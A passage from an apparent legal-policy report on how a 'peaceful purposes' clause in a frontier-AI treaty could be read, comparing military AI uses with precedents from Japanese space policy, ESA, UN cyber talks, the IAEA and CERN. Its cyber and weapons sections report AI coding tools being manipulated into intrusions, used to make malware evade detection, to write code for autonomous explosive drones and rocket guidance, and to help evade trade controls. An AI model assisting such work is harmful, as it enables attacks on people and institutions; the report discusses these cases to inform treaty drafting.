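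The non-military reading needs a definition of "military", and governments do not share one. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) note that some countries use their armed forces for policing, border control, medical deliveries and flood relief, while others confine them to defence. A lawyer could therefore apply the reading by user, excluding everything that armed forces do, or by activity, excluding only work that is military in nature. The test by activity would let soldiers do peaceful work, as the Antarctic Treaty does when it permits military personnel to support science.

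| Use | Non-military reading | Non-aggressive reading | Fact that would settle a doubtful case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administration | Excluded if the office serves the armed forces | Allowed | Whom the office serves |
| Logistics | Excluded, except perhaps relief supplies | Allowed, unless it supplies an unlawful attack | Which operation the supplies are for |
| Intelligence analysis | Excluded, except perhaps work such as disease warning | Allowed, unless it prepares an unlawful attack | Who receives the analysis and how they act on it |
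| Cyber defence | Excluded on military networks | Allowed | Whose network it protects, and whether it damages anyone else's |
| Offensive cyber operations | Excluded if military; unclear for a civilian spy agency | Spying usually allowed; destructive attacks only where force is lawful | The damage done, and the legal ground for it |
| Target selection | Excluded | Allowed in a lawful operation | Whether the operation is lawful |
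| Autonomous weapons | Excluded | Allowed in a lawful operation | Whether the operation is lawful |
| Weapons research | Excluded | Allowed, unless it is part of a planned unlawful attack | Whether the product is a weapon; whether an attack is planned |

"Allowed" here means only that the clause would not forbid the use. Other law might.

### Office work, supply and intelligence

The Pentagon's platform for frontier models, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.2 million users, according to Stanley. They have more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. One of Stanley's examples searches the US Code, the body of federal statutes, to meet legislative requirements, and another gives guidance on the law of armed conflict. Neither task is a use of force. But Persi Paoli and colleagues count even finance and procurement tools as part of the military domain when armed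 forces use them, because these tools help the forces mobilise.

Searching a statute may count as a "measure of a military nature" if it serves a military purpose. A naval clerk who orders food for an Antarctic research station is probably not taking such a measure, since the station's purpose is science. The case for exempting a clerk at army headquarters is weaker, because that clerk's paperwork keeps an army running. By the same reasoning, the non-military reading would exclude even the agent that explains the law of armed conflict, although its advice might prevent an unlawful attack.

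In logistics, a model predicts when equipment will fail, selects where to store supplies or plans a convoy's route. US Indo-Pacific Command is building a "Joint Sustainment Decision Tool" for such work. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the US military used in the 1990s, before frontier AI existed, to plan the movement of people and supplies for a war against Iraq. Under the non-aggressive reading, whether that use was peaceful would depend on whether the war was lawful, not on how the software worked.

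Intelligence analysts use models to translate, summarise, compare images and search for patterns. McFaul and Bresnick report that a PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system that would do all of this and also analyse flight paths. It is fairly clear that the non-military reading excludes such a system and that the non-aggressive reading allows it unless the analysis is used to prepare an unlawful attack.

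One request in the CSET collection is harder to classify. Someone in the PLA wanted a language model to monitor online data for early signs of infectious disease, which a health ministry might also order. The test by user would exclude the system because an army asked for it. The test by activity would probably allow it if the warnings went to doctors, but it would look military if they went only to officers planning a campaign.

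### Cyber operations

In cyber defence, a model reads network records, flags unusual behaviour and suggests repairs. Doing this on a military network is military activity, but the non-aggressive reading allows it. It is less clear whether that reading allows a defender to act outside its own network. Probasco and colleagues describe a PLA request for an "active cyber defense" platform that would hunt for intruders, lure them into decoy systems, trace them to their point of origin and take other aggressive countermeasures. Most people would still consider tracing an attacker to be defence, but a countermeasure that disabled the attacker's computers could amount to force if it did enough damage.

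Offensive operations already involve frontier models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into about thirty organisations. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying the attackers had used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves". A second group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. The group targeted Ukrainian officials and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system.

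Both groups were spying. Lawyers do not usually treat espionage as a use of force, so the non-aggressive reading would not prohibit these operations, even though they break the laws of the countries where the victims live. If an agent shut down a hospital's power supply and patients died, the effects would resemble those of a bomb, and whether the same reading allowed the attack would depend on whether the attacker had acted in self-defence. The non-military reading has a different weakness, because many foreign intelligence services are civilian agencies and a test by user that covered only armed forces would miss them.

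### Targets, weapons and research

Target selection is the best-known military use of AI, and the non-aggressive reading produces its strangest result there. Maven's software picks out objects in images, combines them with other intelligence and helps officers decide what to strike first. Stanley credits it with reducing the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who warns that officers have very little time to check what the system proposes.

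On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports cite US officials confirming American involvement and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Under the non-military reading, the clause would rule out the targeting system whatever the inquiry found. Under the non-aggressive reading, the children's deaths would not make the use of AI "non-peaceful" if the war itself was lawful self-defence. The strike's legality would be judged separately, under the laws of war.

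Iran's ambassador to the UN, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council in November that technology should serve "exclusively peaceful purposes, not aggression, domination or violations of state sovereignty". His contrast between "peaceful" and "aggression" fits the non-aggressive reading, and he accused the United States and Israel of two wars of aggression. Under that reading, governments could judge every use of Maven in the war, including fuel planning, without knowing anything about the system. They would conclude that all of the uses broke such a clause if they agreed with Darzi, or that none did if they thought the war lawful.

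The same is true of autonomous weapons, although here the AI carries out the attack. The Pentagon is testing a "semi-autonomous" drone swarm called Swarm Forge, and the PLA has requested, in one document, a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In the most detailed case, a team in Russia, likely freelancers, used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. A small model on board each drone could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto circuit boards. Its demonstration target was in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. Most UN members regard Russia's invasion as a breach of the Charter. On that view, the non-aggressive reading would forbid a Russian unit to use the software but allow a Ukrainian unit to use it to resist the invasion.

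Claude helped write the code for these drones but didn't fly them, so its part was weapons research. In that category, a frontier model may finish its work years before anyone fires the weapon. Anthropic also found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of software engineers to build guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. The non-military reading would exclude this work from the first line of code, while under the non-aggressive reading a state could design a rocket until the design became part of a plan for an unlawful attack.

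Two Chinese cases show that the type of weapon is little help in sorting military uses. One customer used Claude to specify a system that destroys incoming torpedoes, which the non-military reading excludes even though it is clearly defensive. Another built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, then changed its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. An interpreter would need evidence of a plan to attack before calling even that aggressive. Armies simulate wars they never start, and a simulation on a researcher's computer is not a use of force and, if no one outside knows of it, not a threat of force either.

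### Finding a flaw to repair it or to exploit it

Defenders and attackers both want a model to search a program for flaws that would let an outsider take control, and they often want the same proof that a flaw is real. Helping defenders can therefore mean having the model do an attacker's work. To show defenders which weaknesses to close, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic, they did so far faster than a human expert could have.

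Even knowing who the user is may not be enough to tell the two purposes apart. One extortionist in Anthropic's misuse report claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies under their "bug bounty" programmes, which reward people who report flaws. The same person had broken into both companies and extorted them. Whether the search for flaws was useful to the companies or criminal depended on what the person did with the results.

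When a military cyber unit uses a model to find software flaws, the classification depends on whose software it examines, whether the owner consented, and whether the unit reports, stores or uses the flaw. The non-military reading excludes all three outcomes. The non-aggressive reading clearly allows reporting and probably allows storage, since an unused flaw harms no one. Whether it allows an attack depends on the attack's damage and legal basis. The unit might store a flaw for a year before deciding what to do with it, so it may not be clear at first which category the model's work belongs to.

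### Reading satellite images for relief or for targeting

A model that marks damage by comparing images from before and after an event can serve both relief agencies and military commanders. A relief agency can use it after an earthquake to learn which buildings have collapsed and which roads are passable, while a commander can use it after an air raid to learn whether the bombs destroyed a building or whether to send more aircraft. The PLA asked for algorithms that measure structural damage in panoramic drone images. Probasco and colleagues classify the request as battle damage assessment, but a civil protection agency could describe its own task in the same words.

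To work around this ambiguity, the CSET researchers separated targeting from general surveillance by looking for explicit mentions of a "target" and for the higher data quality that guiding a weapon usually requires. The first clue can mislead, because the Chinese term for "target detection" may also mean detecting any object. For requests about the sea, they found it "difficult, if not impossible" to tell research and routine safety from military use, so they assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer. That assumption is reasonable in a study of military procurement, but in a treaty it would amount to the test by user, and it would misclassify an army's use of the system to find earthquake survivors.

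Who receives the output is a better guide. The same map of damaged buildings could reach both rescue teams and the officers planning the next raid on the same afternoon. The rescue teams' use is peaceful on the non-aggressive reading and on the non-military reading by activity. The non-military reading excludes the officers' use, while under the non-aggressive reading its status depends on whether the raid is lawful.

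### Forecasting spare parts for upkeep or for an invasion

A parts forecast combines maintenance records with the hours aircraft will fly. Suppose an air force has 100 transport aircraft and a certain fuel pump lasts 500 flying hours on average. If each aircraft flies 50 hours a month, the fleet flies 5,000 hours and needs about 10 new pumps. If the staff entered 150 hours instead, the same model and calculation would give about 30.

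The larger number could reflect an invasion, but a big exercise or a famine airlift would produce it too. The non-military reading prohibits both the routine forecast and the invasion forecast, but perhaps allows the one for the airlift. The non-aggressive reading prohibits only the invasion forecast. The planner who ran that forecast may not know what the hours were for, and the government may not have decided yet. Because the non-aggressive reading then depends on a decision someone else makes later, it gives the planner almost no guidance.

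Requests that are harmless individually can still form a pattern. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotations and write tender documents, at least partly for Russian government and defence customers. He asked for German magnetometers, sensors that measure magnetic fields, and said the customer wanted them for biomedical work. Anthropic wrote that each request seemed "individually mundane". But his briefings to his director, which Claude also helped to write, openly described a scheme to evade European trade controls. Few users will explain their plans so openly, and it is a separate question whether inspectors could identify a military purpose without such an explanation.

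### What the two readings leave a drafter with

The non-military reading would require the Pentagon to close GenAI.mil as well as Maven. It would prohibit using AI for recruitment, procurement, translation and legal advice, and if it also covered training, it would stop the computing centres where the Pentagon plans to train large models on classified data. A drafter could add exceptions for medicine, disaster relief or office work, but every exception would restore the military's access to models it could also use for strikes. Stanley's list for Grok, for example, includes both recruitment and targeting.

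The non-aggressive reading would restrict very few of these uses. Under it, whether a use of AI is allowed depends on whether the war, raid or sabotage it supports is lawful. Sometimes a model's action is itself the attack, as when an agent destroys a power grid or a drone chooses a person and detonates. Even then, the test is whether the attack is lawful, as it would be for a human pilot who did the same thing.

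Many people who want to limit military AI would probably like to permit its use for payroll and forbid its use for targeting, or at least treat the two differently. Neither reading distinguishes them. The non-military reading forbids both, while the non-aggressive reading permits both in a lawful war and forbids both when they serve an unlawful one. A drafter who wants the distinction will therefore have to name the functions in each category.

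## Judging whether the words would bind or would legitimise defence uses

A government with large armed forces would probably read a bare promise to use frontier AI "for peaceful purposes" as ruling out only aggression. Critics object that such a promise would change nothing, because states already have a duty to refrain from aggression (the redundancy argument). They also object that it would do harm, because armies could cite it as approval of what they were doing anyway (the legitimation argument). Both arguments can be right, because a promise that adds no legal duty can still have political effects.

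### The redundancy argument

The argument has three steps:

1. On the non-aggressive reading, the clause forbids a state to use frontier AI only as part of a threat or use of force that breaks the UN Charter.
2. Article 2(4) of the Charter already forbids UN members to threaten or use such force, with AI or by any other means.
3. The clause therefore gives UN members no new duty of conduct.

Persoz makes the same objection in space law, arguing that interpreters who equate "peaceful purposes" with Article 2(4) empty the principle of its content.

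Step 2 is hard to dispute, since nearly every state belongs to the UN. Step 1 has a small gap, because Article 2(4) covers acts while a peaceful-purposes clause covers purposes. Suppose a general staff secretly uses a model to plan an unlawful invasion, and the government then drops the plan. The secret plan is neither a threat nor a use of force, but the state arguably used the model for a purpose that was not peaceful. On that view the clause would cover preparation, which accounts for much military use of AI. The practical gain would be modest, because other parties would have to learn of the plan and prove what it was for, and the planners could usually call it a precaution.

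Under the non-aggressive reading, the clause would also have the same limits as the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) of the Charter applies to members "in their international relations", so a government that used a model against its own citizens would not break the clause.

### Replies, and the provisions they need

Lawyers presume that negotiators put words into a treaty for a reason. The Vienna Convention does not name this principle of effectiveness, but interpreters derive it from the general rule in Article 31. If "peaceful purposes" would have no effect under the non-aggressive reading, interpreters have a reason to prefer a reading that gives the phrase some effect.

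This reply needs no further text, but it is weak. States often repeat existing duties in new treaties, as they did in Article 301 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The presumption also does not show which extra duty the parties wanted, since they might have meant to ban all military use or only weapons work.

Even a repeated duty can have new consequences. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious enough breach of a treaty can entitle the other parties to suspend it. If an AI agreement also gave its members something valuable, such as access to chips or shared safety research, an aggressor could lose that benefit. This depends entirely on what else the agreement contains, as do most of the other things a clause might add:

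| Possible addition | Would the bare words achieve it? | What the treaty would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports on military uses | No | A rule on what to report, to whom and how often |
| A forum for complaints | No | A committee or court with power to hear them, and no exemption for military disputes |
| A burden of justification | Only as political pressure | A rule that the state using the model must show that a disputed use is peaceful |
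| Effects in domestic law | In some countries | A duty to pass legislation that binds named agencies |
| Loss of benefits after a breach | Partly | Benefits worth losing |

A forum for disputes might matter most. States can already complain about aggression to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China and Russia are among the five permanent members that can veto its decisions. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. Iran obtained a hearing over American attacks on its oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 because a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries sent disputes to the court. In 2003 the court found that the attacks did not qualify as lawful self-defence, although it rejected Iran's claim on other grounds. An AI treaty with a similar provision could give states access to a court that the UN Charter alone does not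 provide.

In such cases most of the constraint comes from the added provision. Governments could agree to report their military uses of AI without a peaceful-purposes clause. The clause would give a committee a standard for judging the reports, but if "peaceful" means "non-aggressive", that standard would be the one already in the UN Charter.

### The legitimation argument

States may generally do what international law does not forbid, so an army can already use a model to plan fuel deliveries without anyone's approval. Suppose its government signs a treaty reserving frontier AI for peaceful purposes and declares that defence is peaceful. The planning remains legal, but the defence ministry can now describe it as a use that the treaty's other parties have accepted. It could quote the treaty to a parliament hesitant about the budget, or to a developer whose staff object to military contracts.

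The main counterargument is that governments would claim a right to defensive use anyway. They can already cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, and no rule prohibits military AI. On this view, the clause would give them a convenient text to quote but would not change what they do.

The disagreement is about whether a peaceful-purposes clause helps cause military uses or is only cited to defend them. Officials quoting the clause is weak evidence that it legitimises those uses, because officials quote whatever text is useful. Stronger evidence would be armed forces going without a capability under one reading of the clause and acquiring it after the reading changed. A clause can also add little legitimacy to military use if everyone already regards it as normal.

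### Japan's space programme

On 9 May 1969 the lower house of Japan's parliament resolved that the country would develop and use rockets and spacecraft only for peaceful purposes. Ishikawa, the Socialist member who proposed the resolution, explained that "peaceful" meant "non-military". In a 2012 paper on space diplomacy and security, Japan's Cabinet Office describes the resolution as a stopgap until parliament could pass a basic law on space, which took 39 years.

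A Diet resolution expresses the members' will and does not normally bind the government in law. But the Diet also wrote "exclusively for peaceful purposes" into the statute that founded Japan's space development agency (translated in the UN space office's *Selected Examples of National Laws Governing Space Activities*). That statute was binding, and the government interpreted the phrase as non-military there, as it did in the resolution.

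The restriction limited Japan's military in practice. Suzuki (2007), in *Space*, notes that Japan spent more on defence than all but two other countries, yet its Self-Defense Forces could not develop or operate their own satellites and bought commercial images and communications instead. Tansa's *Buying Policy* quotes a 2006 policy document, part of a business campaign for change, that called the resolution an "obstacle". The campaign also suggests that the resolution was binding, since companies would otherwise have had little reason to oppose it.

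The Japanese government loosened its reading of "peaceful purposes" in small steps and had to defend them in the Diet. In 1983 members asked whether troops on Iwo Jima could use a civilian communications satellite. The government replied that the telephone company had a legal duty to serve all customers without discrimination. Two years later the navy wanted to receive broadcasts through Fleetsat, an American military satellite, during exercises in the United States.

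The government answered on 6 February 1985 with what became known as the generalisation theory. The forces could not use satellites directly to kill or destroy, but they could use satellites already in general use and any with equivalent functions. Fleetsat qualified because it relayed messages, as civilian satellites did. The Cabinet Office traces the idea to an earlier argument that Japan could own nuclear-powered submarines if merchant ships came to use nuclear propulsion.

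After North Korea fired a missile over Japan in 1998, the Japanese government decided to build spy satellites. Many commercial satellites with similar functions were still only planned, so the government argued that they would probably be in general use by the time Japan's own began operating. Three days after that decision, it approved research with the United States on missile defence. Civilians don't use missile interceptors, so the government instead argued that missile defence was purely defensive and that Japan had no alternative. That argument came close to the non-aggressive reading a decade before the law changed.

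The old reading still had some force. According to Wilson (2020), an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, the spy satellites' technology could be no more sophisticated than what the market offered, and the Self-Defense Forces could not own or operate them. JIIA, a Tokyo research institute, confirms that their images were no sharper than commercial ones. The government put the satellites under the Cabinet Secretariat, which, according to Suzuki, had too few staff to oversee their development.

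The resolution also complicated the purchase. Under a 1990 trade accord with the United States, Japan had to let foreign companies bid for civilian satellites. To reserve the contracts for Japanese companies, officials would have had to admit that the satellites were military, which would have violated the resolution. They settled on "crisis management satellites" with both civilian and military purposes.

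The 2008 Basic Space Law removed most of these difficulties. Article 2 requires Japan's space activities to comply with international agreements and the pacifism of its constitution, while Article 14 requires the state to promote space development that contributes to national security. Hashimoto's *Japanese Space Security Policy and Utilization* describes this as a move from allowing only non-military use to a "global standard" of non-aggressive use. After the law passed, the defence ministry acquired its own communications satellites, a 2012 law let the civilian space agency work on defence, and in January 2020 the government announced a military space unit.

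The words therefore restricted more than unlawful force for nearly four decades. This counts against the claim that the clause is redundant only if "peaceful" means "non-military", a reading Japan's government had largely accepted. The argument that the words legitimise defence uses fits the period after 2008 better. Even then, approval for those uses came mainly from the articles that explicitly mention security, and the word "peaceful" could not have provided it alone.

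### Japan's 1985 rule applied to frontier AI

A drafter might adapt the 1985 rule to let armed forces use any AI function already in general civilian use, but forbid them to use a model directly to kill or destroy.

In the imagined ministry, the analyst's summaries, the logistics officer's fuel plans and the cyber unit's search for software flaws would all pass, because civilians use models for the same tasks. Whether the missile engineer's work would pass depends on how abstractly one describes the function. Writing control software is in general civilian use, but guiding a warhead is not. Japan's government chose the abstract description in 1985, when it considered whether Fleetsat relayed messages, not whether those messages were naval. Under that approach, identifying objects in satellite images would also pass, as would much of what the Maven targeting system does before an officer orders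 a strike.

The rule restrained Japan because capable satellites spread slowly among civilians. Hashimoto notes that some other countries had military satellites that far outperformed civilian ones, while Japan's forces were restricted to commonly used functions. Developers of frontier AI sell general-purpose models to companies and the public as well as to ministries, so an army would seldom have to wait long for a function to become common. If it did, its government could use the 1998 argument that the function would soon be in general use, which would be plausible for most AI functions.

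The ban on direct killing would still cover a drone that detonated on a person its onboard model had chosen, but the word "directly" would probably exclude a model that recommended targets to an officer.

Wilson's two conditions would restrict more than the 1985 rule itself, and neither requires anyone to decide what "peaceful" means. A limit on performance would exclude models better than anything on general sale, which might include those the Pentagon plans to train on classified data. A ban on ownership would leave the model weights with the developer, which could still refuse some requests.

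### The European Space Agency

Under its 1975 founding convention, the European Space Agency promotes cooperation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". The agency told Parsonson, writing in *Europe in Space*, that it and its member states had consistently read this phrase in line with the UN Charter and the Outer Space Treaty, and that the phrase prohibits only "aggressive activities that threaten or breach the peace".

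The claim of consistency is doubtful. In remarks the agency published in 2002, Jean-Pol Poncelet, a former Belgian defence minister, said that the phrase no longer had the meaning its founders intended and now "basically comes down to 'non-aggressive'" (quoted in Finabel, 2024). Sarah Madden, a space lawyer, told Parsonson that the agency stayed out of defence in its early years and had used the broader reading for at least 20 years.

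Member governments did not amend the European Space Agency's convention. The agency's director general, Josef Aschbacher, said in October 2025 that no change was necessary because "the wording 'peaceful purposes' is really interpreted for defence", according to Space4Peace's *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*. His best evidence was that the member governments had asked him to propose a defence programme.

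The reasoning is fairly sound legally, because all 23 member states had reportedly agreed. The space powers cannot show as much agreement for their reading of the Outer Space Treaty. The reasoning still sounds circular, since the programme is permitted because governments accept the reading, and is also the evidence that they accept it.

In November 2025 ESA's member states approved €1.35 billion over three years, about 6 per cent of the agency's new budget, for a programme called European Resilience from Space. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025) reports that ESA had never before funded an initiative to support its members' defence programmes. ESA called the mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a "historic change", which also fits poorly with a consistent reading of the peaceful-purposes clause. In September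 2026 it paid two companies, ICEYE and Leonardo, to study designs for an EU satellite service that will support security and defence (ESA, 2026).

The redundancy argument looks strong here. The agency has no armed forces, so a ban on aggression forbids almost nothing it might otherwise do. It is harder to judge whether the clause legitimised defence uses. By relying on interpretation, the governments avoided an amendment that every member would have had to accept. But if the founders had never mentioned peaceful purposes, the governments would have needed neither. The clause therefore gave the agency no extra freedom, and it may have kept the agency out of defence for its first decades. In 2025, it gave governments a respectable way to describe a decision they had already made.

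### UN texts on information technology

UN members have discussed the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs) since 1998. In 2013 a group of government experts agreed that the UN Charter applies to states' use of ICTs. The UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR's *International law* (2026) quotes the group's view that international law is essential to a "peaceful and accessible ICT environment". In later talks, many delegations wanted states to promote the use of ICTs for "exclusively peaceful purposes". The reports from these discussions are not treaties, and their voluntary norms do not legally bind states.

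Governments built cyber forces in the same years. Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe (2026), in *Existing and potential threats*, trace this through the UN reports. In 2010, experts wrote that states and others were using ICTs for intelligence and in connection with armed conflict. The development of ICTs for military purposes became a theme of the talks in 2014 and 2015. By July 2025, a working group open to all UN members agreed that conflicts in several regions had already involved ICTs.

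Delegations argued about whether to keep the strict wording, but no government formally reinterpreted "peaceful" here. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes the last round of negotiations, in which the United States, Italy, El Salvador and Brazil wanted to soften or remove the reference to exclusively peaceful use. They argued that states were already using ICTs in conflicts and that the report should insist on compliance with international law. Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia, Cuba and China wanted to keep the reference because they feared that weakening it would seem to legitimise force in cyberspace.

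The negotiators dropped "exclusively". In paragraph 15 of the final report (UN OEWG, 2025), states note that some of them are developing military ICT capabilities, then highlight the need to use ICTs consistently with international law and "to promote their use for peaceful purposes". Paragraph 33 adds that the voluntary norms are not meant to prohibit action that international law otherwise allows, which is close to an official statement of the redundancy argument.

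Governments that favour the strict wording do not necessarily restrain their own forces. Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe cite a joint statement by a group that included China, Russia and Iran as one of the calls for complete non-militarisation of ICTs. China's army had by then issued its request for an "active cyber defense" platform. A government that expects to keep building cyber forces whatever a report recommends gives up little by supporting strict wording, and may embarrass its rivals.

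There is little evidence that dropping "exclusively" legitimised military uses. States had developed military cyber capabilities before the negotiators dropped the word, so its removal cannot have caused that development. The final report also discusses those capabilities in its chapter on threats, which suggests that it was not approving of them. Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe found a similar dispute over the laws of war, in which some states argued that emphasising those laws could make cyber operations seem legitimate. That objection would count against the laws of war in general, because any rule about how to fight could seem to accept fighting.

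### What three histories cannot prove

It is hard to separate the effect of Japan's 1969 resolution from the effects of its constitution, neighbours and American alliance. The constitution is an especially difficult rival explanation to rule out. SpaceNews reports that politicians honoured the resolution because they associated it with the constitution's renunciation of war. *Japan Opens Up Way For Military Use of Outer Space* (2008) likewise explains the non-military reading as a way to comply with that provision.

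Under the same constitution, Japan's Self-Defense Forces owned destroyers and fighter aircraft throughout the decades in which they could not own a spy satellite. This suggests that the peaceful-purposes rule for space restricted them more than the constitution alone did. The comparison is not proof, because the alliance with the United States already gave Japan much of the intelligence and communications it needed from space, so its forces had less reason to press for satellites than for ships.

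The change in 2008 also has several possible causes. North Korea tested missiles in 2006 and China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007, but Wilson argues that the shift began in the 1980s and that industry lobbying contributed. Japanese companies had designs for spy satellites before North Korea fired its missile in 1998. Parsonson links the European agency's defence work to bolder adversaries and less reliable allies. If the agency had kept to a strict reading of "peaceful purposes", governments might have funded the same satellites through another body. States would probably have built cyber forces without any UN reports.

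Governments loosened the wording or its interpretation in all three cases, so these cases cannot show how often peaceful-purposes language is weakened. In Antarctica, by contrast, a strict rule is still in place. The three texts were also a national rule, the charter of a civilian agency and a series of voluntary reports, none of which imposed mutual obligations on rival armed forces, as a treaty on frontier AI would.

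Japanese ministers had to justify new military uses of space to a parliament that could object, whereas states in the UN talks could build cyber forces without accounting for them to anyone. That may be why the words restrained Japan for longer, but Japan's constitution and its alliance could also explain the difference, so the idea would be worth testing in other cases.

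## Choosing what the clause covers

A peaceful-purposes clause can cover everything a state does with frontier AI, or only what the state receives from others or shares with them, such as a shipment of chips or time on a foreign data centre. The choice affects how many governments would sign and how much military work the clause would leave unrestricted.

### The whole programme or only the supplied part

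A clause covering each party's whole AI programme might oblige it to use frontier AI only for peaceful purposes. The clause would cover a model that a defence ministry trained at home on its own chips, and every party would have the same duty. But armed forces would have to give up tools they already have in return only for other states' promises. Because each state made those tools itself, no supplier could withdraw them after a breach.

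Under a tied clause, the recipient promises to use the supplied chips peacefully and risks losing later deliveries if it breaks the promise, but it can still use its own chips for any purpose. This makes strict wording easier to accept, because a government that would never renounce military AI might still keep one shipment out of military use. However, the clause restricts recipients but not suppliers, and the states with chips to spare probably also have the most military AI.

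The clause could instead apply to places, as the Antarctic Treaty does, for example by listing certain data centres and reserving them for peaceful use. The parties to that treaty wanted to keep armies off the continent, so military manoeuvres held elsewhere did not defeat its purpose. But weights are easy to copy, so an air force could move its targeting model from a listed data centre to an unlisted one and use it as before. A list would restrain the air force only if it included nearly every large data centre the state could use, and it would then amount to a clause on the whole programme.

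### Nuclear aid that must not "further any military purpose"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed tied clause. Under Article II of its Statute, which opened for signature in 1956, the agency must ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose". A state that wants help with a reactor must explain the project's purpose and extent. If the agency's board approves, the state signs an agreement promising not to use the help for any military purpose and accepting checks.

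This wording avoids most of the argument over what "peaceful" means. A reactor for a submarine that only guarded its country's coast would be peaceful if "peaceful" means non-aggressive, but it would clearly further a military purpose. States could accept such strict wording because the Statute does not impose checks on reactors they build without the agency's help.

If a state breaks its promise, the board calls on it to remedy the breach and reports the breach to all members and the UN. If the state does not do so within a reasonable time, the board can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. Disputes about the Statute that negotiation does not settle go to the International Court of Justice, unless the states involved agree on another method. A state that leaves the agency remains bound by its project agreements. Someone drafting an AI clause could copy the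 last two provisions.

The agency's early rules on safeguards, its system of records, reports and inspections, take the condition further. The board approved these rules, known as INFCIRC/66, in 1965. The 1968 version, *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)*, applies to supplied nuclear material and to what a state makes with it. If a reactor turns some of the supplied uranium fuel into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, safeguards cover that plutonium too. If the state then uses the plutonium as fuel in a second reactor, safeguards also cover any new plutonium produced there. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a model trained on supplied chips and a second model trained on text that the first one had written.

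Some of the nuclear rules have no workable equivalent for model weights. For example, when safeguarded material provides less than 30 per cent of the fissionable isotopes in a reactor, safeguards apply to the same percentage of the plutonium. If supplied chips provide 20 per cent of the compute used to train a model, no corresponding 20 per cent of the weights can be set aside. The drafter would have to choose a threshold above which the clause covers the whole model, and a state that wanted to avoid the clause would stay just under that threshold.

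Safeguards on nuclear material can end, for instance when the state returns it to the supplier or uses it up. A state that returned model weights could keep a copy, and running the model does not use them up. An obligation on weights would therefore have to last indefinitely or expire on an agreed date.

The Statute's condition covers supplied information as well as objects, but under the 1968 rules, supplied information alone does not bring the material made with it under safeguards. That gap mattered less for nuclear weapons because a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium. With AI, the model file is most of what the recipient needs, and the chips to run it are on general sale.

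### A laboratory with no military work

The European physics laboratory CERN has an older and simpler provision. Under Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and must publish its results or make them generally available. The rule restricts the laboratory but not the armed forces of its member states, which can read the published results like anyone else.

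CERN's ban on military work and its duty to publish support each other, because secret weapons work is hard to hide in a laboratory that has to publish. In a joint AI laboratory, the two rules would conflict. Publishing a frontier model's weights would make it available to every army. Keeping them secret would protect the ban on military work but leave outsiders with less evidence that the laboratory was following it. As a compromise, the laboratory could publish its methods and safety findings but withhold the weights, although a capable state could use detailed methods to train a similar model.

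Article III lets member states withhold information if they consider that sharing it would harm their security. They can therefore keep their military research out of the laboratory while passing the laboratory's knowledge to their militaries. Few people worry about that transfer in particle physics, but it would be the main reason for having a clause on frontier AI.

CERN's rule is hard to remove because every member state must accept an amendment in writing. Governments could still reinterpret it, as the European Space Agency's member states reinterpreted "peaceful purposes", but CERN's wording, "no concern with work for military requirements", is much harder to reinterpret.

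### Civil clauses at German universities

Many German universities have adopted civil clauses (*Zivilklauseln*), which commit their research, and often their teaching, to civilian or peaceful ends. Like CERN's rule, a civil clause applies to a shared institution and does not restrict the state's own army. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats (CDU), counts about 60 universities with such clauses and five federal states that have or once had them in their university laws.

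Evidence on compliance is thin, partly because nobody collects it systematically. The German government admitted in an answer published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that it had no overview of which universities had clauses. Most of the evidence comes from campaigners. The student union at Bremen (AStA der Universität Bremen) complained of "renewed breaches" of the university's civil clause in *AStA schockiert über erneute Verstöße gegen die Zivilklausel an der Universität Bremen* (2013). Citing the broadcaster NDR, it said the Pentagon had given contracts worth about €10 million to at least 18 German universities since 2000, including Bremen and others with civil clauses. That averages at most about €43,000 per university per year. Pentagon funding also doesn't prove that the research was military, because the Pentagon pays for basic science too.

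At that time Bremen's clause was a university senate resolution urging researchers to refuse topics and funds that could serve armaments. Such a commitment is only a declaration of intent, and breaking it has no legal consequences (Humanistische Union, *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten*). Since 2015 Bremen's state law has required universities to pursue "exclusively peaceful purposes" and to set up a procedure for keeping to their civil clauses. In 2020, Hurwitz and Rundé, who want strict enforcement, found in *Arbeitsgruppe* that the University of Bremen still had no transparent procedure.

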